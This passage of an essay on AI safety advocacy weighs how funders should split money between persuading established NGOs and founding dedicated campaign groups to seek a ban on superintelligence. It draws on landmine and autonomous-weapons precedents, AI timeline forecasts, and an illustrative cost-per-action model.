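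AI also differs from landmines in its civilian benefits. Opponents of landmines used studies to show that the weapons had little effect on the outcome of wars. Campaigners can't make a similar argument about AI, which people use every day at work, in hospitals and at school. They can reply that none of these uses requires superintelligence, but the companies will answer that the same research produces both. The companies will also ask where campaigners would draw the line between the two. Autonomous weapons are a better precedent for that question than landmines, because negotiators have spent years trying to define a capability that has no fixed physical form. Frontier AI may be easier to detect than autonomous weapons, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres, while the software that makes a drone autonomous can't be seen from outside.

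Speed is the hardest problem. The Stop Killer Robots coalition formed in 2012, and government experts will still be drafting in 2028. On that timetable, an AI campaign that started in 2027 would still be waiting for a draft in 2043. The landmine campaign took only about five years from its founding to a signed treaty. At that pace, the AI campaign would finish in 2032, but ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

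## Dividing money and time between the two routes

A funder with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on persuading established NGOs and how much on a dedicated organization. An organization's director has to divide staff time between the same two routes. Both decisions depend heavily on how quickly each route produces results.

### How long each route has taken

Counted in months from the first known approach, the best-documented cases compare as follows.

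| Case | Clock starts | Endorsement | Active campaigning | Bill or treaty talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, from Noel Sharkey's first appeal | 2007 | About 65 | About 70 | About 75 |
| Autonomous weapons, from Article 36's call for a ban | March 2012 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, from the New Orleans meeting | January 2026 | 1 | 7 or fewer | None yet |
| ControlAI in Britain | September 2024 | 15 | 16 or fewer | 24 |
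| ControlAI in Canada | July 2025 | 11 | 12 or fewer | None yet |

The milestones are only roughly equivalent. For the autonomous weapons campaign, they are seven NGOs agreeing to form a coalition, the coalition's public launch, and states agreeing to hold talks. For the declaration, they are publication and Ekō's petition. ControlAI approached lawmakers directly, so its British milestones are 100 signatures, debates in the House of Lords and Alex Sobel's bill. In Canada, ControlAI's statement became public after 11 months. Its one lobbyist there prompted a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think-tank CeSIA.

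Two of the starting dates make the work look faster than it was. Max Tegmark had been talking to the teachers' union for months before New Orleans, and nobody has published the date of the first approach. ControlAI spent about a year on other campaigns before it began its briefings, and its British bill took 35 months if counted from October 2023.

The first two rows describe the same campaign. Sharkey waited more than five years for the big NGOs, while Article 36 needed eight months because some of them were nearly ready by 2012. On frontier AI, unions, consumer groups and some churches now look nearly ready too. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still look about as far from ready as the big NGOs were in 2007, at least on superintelligence. A funder's estimate of how fast established NGOs will move should therefore depend on which NGOs they are and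 how much persuading others have already done.

Both routes took about two years to produce a bill or talks once an effort was properly under way. Laws take longer, and even Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, an unusually successful campaign, needed three and a half years to get one passed.

### AI forecasts as a deadline

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose researchers include Daniel Kokotajlo, sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what campaigners mean by superintelligence.

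The forecasters rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The range is wide, as METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But the forecasters' simpler extrapolations, some of which use other data, also mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

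The end of 2027 is 13 months from early December 2026. None of the efforts in the table produced a bill or treaty talks that quickly. If the forecast is right, someone who founds a group now, or first approaches a reluctant NGO, will probably be too late to influence the law. In that case, the money would do more good at organizations that already have supporters and a demand, such as ControlAI, which has a bill in Parliament, or Food & Water Watch, which has begun to mobilize its members.

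Congress may be moving at a similar speed. The CeSIA essay, written in about July, counts 40 members who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks), and says the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. If that continued, more than half of Congress would have spoken up by about October 2027. But talking about a danger is much easier than voting to stop it, and the essay counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them politically.

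The forecasts may well be wrong. They have moved a lot within a single year and could move back. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, they inferred from METR's report an acceleration that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance in August.

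If superintelligence takes another ten years, the slow partners become much more attractive. An NGO that takes three years to decide could spend seven campaigning, and its experience of treaty talks would matter more than a new group's head start. The new group would also have to keep its donors interested for a decade. The forecasters' range leaves a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will not beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so a funder who accepts that range still has good reason to keep a substantial minority of the budget for slower work.

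AI companies could also crash, which would both delay the technology and reduce the money for campaigning. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several knowledgeable people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One guessed above 10 per cent. Chen suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next $40 billion a year of funding depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed. A union funded by its members' subscriptions is much less exposed to a crash, which is a reason to include some such partners even if they are slow.

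### A simple model

A rough calculation helps to show what the choice depends on:

Expected actions = chance of success × people reached × share of the demand that survives × share who act

An action is something like a call or letter to a lawmaker. Multiplying the number of actions by the surviving share gives less weight to those whose request is vaguer than the original. If the share is 30 per cent, ten letters from a partner's members count as three letters asking for the ban.

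Suppose a funder has $800,000 to spend over 18 months and can either try to persuade 20 established groups or found a new one. All figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Courting 20 groups | Founding one group | Courting with a short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 25%, so 5 groups join | 70% chance of lasting | 10%, so 2 groups join |
| People reached | 1 million per group | 300,000 | 1 million per group |
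| Demand surviving | 30% | 95% | 30% |
| Share who act | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected actions | 3,000 | 3,990 | 1,200 |
| Cost per action | $267 | $201 | $667 |

The new group does better on these numbers, although it reaches far fewer people, because its supporters are ten times as likely to act and they ask for almost exactly what the founder wanted. Courting does better if partners keep more than about 40 per cent of the demand. More generally, courting does better when the success rate multiplied by the share of the demand that partners keep is above 10 per cent. If the success rate were 10 per cent, partners would have to keep practically the whole demand.

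A short deadline also hurts a new group, since it has less time to find supporters. If it reached only 100,000 people, it would produce 1,330 actions, slightly more than the 1,200 from courting. The deadline mostly strengthens the case for funding an organization that already exists. But a donor should count only the extra actions its money makes possible, because people on an established mailing list would have taken some actions without it.

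### Replacing the invented numbers

Some of these inputs have real counterparts. Of the 73 outside organizations represented in New Orleans, 29 endorsed the declaration, or 40 per cent. Only one of the 73, Ekō, is known to have run a large public campaign for it, a success rate of about 1.4 per cent. Ekō has 23 million members, so 20 approaches at that rate would reach 6.3 million people on average, more than the 5 million in the invented example. Courting established NGOs therefore looks more like searching for one very large partner than collecting five medium-sized ones, and most searches on this budget would find none.

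The share of the demand that partners keep varies even more. Six of the declaration's 33 principles, or 18 per cent, concern loss of control. If 0.2 per cent of those 6.3 million people act, counting 18 per cent of their actions gives about 2,300. The paragraph that people sign on some of Ekō's pages doesn't mention a ban, so a strict count would give none. Food & Water Watch asks for the entire ban. Two partners like that with a million members each would produce 4,000 actions, more than five partners of the same size that kept 30 per cent of the demand.

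Sympathetic organizations can drop the demand without outside pressure. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had already signed a call for "red lines" on AI. The groups feared that officials would reject the whole letter if it named a risk the officials disagreed with, so the final text named none, and CeSIA declined to sign. The essay also reports that only 15 of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI used the word "superintelligence". Counting that word misses some relevant submissions, since about 7 per cent raised loss-of-control concerns. Even so, a group's interest in AI policy doesn't mean it will ask for anything about superintelligence.

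The share of people who act depends on what they are asked to do. Ekō's petition for the declaration drew signatures equal to 1.5 per cent of its membership, while its 2025 petition for a prohibition drew 0.02 per cent. About 2 per cent of ControlAI's subscribers write or call when asked, which matches the invented figure for a new group. Calling takes more effort than signing, so the invented 0.2 per cent for an established group's members may be about right.

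Reaching 300,000 people in 18 months is probably too optimistic for a new group, since ControlAI had 180,000 subscribers by the spring of 2026, more than two years after its founding. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to date, but not how many people it had to reach to get them. The 70 per cent remains a guess because nobody seems to have measured how many new AI campaign groups survive. One such group, the Center for AI Policy, lasted about two years.

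At the declaration's 40 per cent endorsement rate and 18 per cent surviving share, courting 20 groups of a million members would yield about 2,900 actions. That is fewer than the 3,990 in the original example but more than twice what a new group would get from 100,000 people. The estimate assumes that every group that endorses goes on to campaign, although most didn't. Small, reasonable adjustments change the ranking, so a funder shouldn't choose a route from this arithmetic alone. It is more useful for choosing partners, because a funder can use it to calculate how many members a group would need to make up for a weaker demand.

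### What the model leaves out

The model treats the two routes as separate, although each can make the other more effective. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for example, had to be founded before it could invite people to New Orleans. An even split of the $800,000 would pay for courting ten groups and founding an organization that reaches 150,000 people. With the other inputs unchanged, this would produce 3,495 actions in total, fewer than founding alone. But if the new organization's expertise raised the success rate with established groups from 25 per cent to just over 33 per cent, the split would produce more actions than either route alone. That increase seems achievable if the new organization has good liaison staff, though having half the money might also make it less likely to last.

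One group's refusal can also lead others to refuse. If 20 groups decide independently, each with a 25 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.3 per cent. If they all follow one gatekeeper, it is 75 per cent. The average number of partners is five in both cases, but spending $800,000 is far riskier in the second. An advocate can reduce the risk by approaching groups in different fields, since a disarmament NGO's refusal is unlikely to influence a teachers' union.

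Lawmakers may weigh actions differently from a campaign. A senator might give more weight to one visit from a state's largest union than to 3,000 emails. Wiblin (2026) says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that elected representatives take personal contact very seriously when it takes a constituent some effort, which favours groups that can get members to visit an office. The model also assigns no value to briefings, although they won ControlAI far more signatures than emails did.

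### What funders and advocates recommend

Much of the published advice comes from people who work in advocacy, and most of it calls for more money. The CeSIA essay calls for at least as many advocates as researchers in American AI governance, and perhaps three times as many, though its author admits an interest in the answer. The essay also asks funders to stop rejecting groups because their work resembles that of existing ones, since officials rarely change their minds until they hear the same message from several independent sources. A charity or a union can be a more independent source than another AI safety group with the same donors.

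Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that volunteer groups may be the most underfunded part of the field and could put more money to use within "weeks, not months". Gates used to run such a group, and most of the organizations in the post wrote their own descriptions. The point about speed is still fair, since a grant that takes six months to approve would use up nearly half the time until the end of 2027.

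Individual donors who agree on founding new groups can still disagree about what matters most and which groups to fund. Michael Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), wants organizations that "credibly and loudly signal" that misaligned AI is their priority, and distrusts groups that seem vague about extinction. In the model's terms, Dickens cares most about the surviving share. Dickens tentatively favoured ControlAI among groups whose donors get no tax deduction, and thought letter-writing campaigns might be the most valuable thing PauseAI US does. But a commenter on Dickens's earlier post, *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), considered donations to PauseAI US harmful and suggested PauseAI's global organization instead.

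In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (garrison, 2026) puts more weight on reach, and recommends recruiting groups with big audiences even if they are partisan and funding right-wing groups as well as left-wing ones. As evidence, Lovely notes that President Trump backed down on tariffs when partisan critics attacked an unpopular policy. A few examples from other issues can't settle the question, and PauseAI US's organizing director is far more worried about AI becoming a party issue. But the advice suits established NGOs, many of which have large audiences because they take sides.

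Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should lead instead. A funder who agreed could give churches, unions and rights groups their own funding for AI work and seats on the steering committee, instead of asking them to sign someone else's text. These groups would then have more power to change what the campaign demands.

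Some donors have chosen to fund elections instead of either route, a trend Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Two days later, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described AI safety committees as a major source of campaign money, while the industry's Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. The CeSIA essay describes this spending as welcome but notes that it rarely reaches the officials who draft and enforce the rules.

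People are still founding groups despite these deadlines. In November, *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposed Firebell, a group whose members would endorse one statement that AI poses a dire threat and then recruit others. Having a single statement limits drift and keeps the group simple to run. However, members would mainly warn people, so another organization would still have to tell lawmakers what to do about the threat.

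### When to move the money

A funder who has chosen a split should decide in advance which results from the first six months would change it. If an advocate has approached ten groups, two have emailed their members, and those emails kept about a quarter of the demand, then the 20 per cent success rate times the quarter kept is 5 per cent. That is half of the 10 per cent needed in the example, so the advocate should maintain those two partnerships and spend the rest of the budget for persuading established groups on a dedicated organization. Ten groups is a small sample, though, and a promising board meeting next month might be a good reason to wait.

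Money should instead move toward established NGOs when a large one adopts the whole demand. If the Sierra Club, for instance, followed Food & Water Watch in asking for a ban on superintelligence, paying for a specialist on its staff would probably achieve more than adding another lobbyist to a new group. Official treaty talks would also favour established NGOs, especially disarmament groups. But if partners left because a government had offered safety tests instead of a ban, a funder who still wanted the ban would have to rely more on dedicated organizations.

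A funder should respond more slowly to forecasts. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts about every quarter, and a funder who rebuilt the budget after each update would have changed direction twice in 2026. It would be sensible to reopen slow approaches, such as one to the ICRC, only after two successive updates had moved the expected date back to 2030 or later. Waiting is riskier when the dates move closer, because three months is already almost a quarter of the time left until the end of 2027. In that case, the funder should immediately stop paying for anything that can't produce a public action within six months.

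Incidents leave even less time. Wiblin expects future ones to make people suddenly more worried about AI, and Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 article by a member of Social Change Lab, argues that such events mostly amplify movements that already exist. CeSIA's head admits that the think-tank reacted too slowly in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A funder could reserve 5 per cent of the budget, or $40,000 in the example, for grants that one person can approve within two days. Most of this reserve should go to groups that can email many supporters that week, even if those supporters joined for another cause, such as protecting a river, rather than to stop superintelligence.
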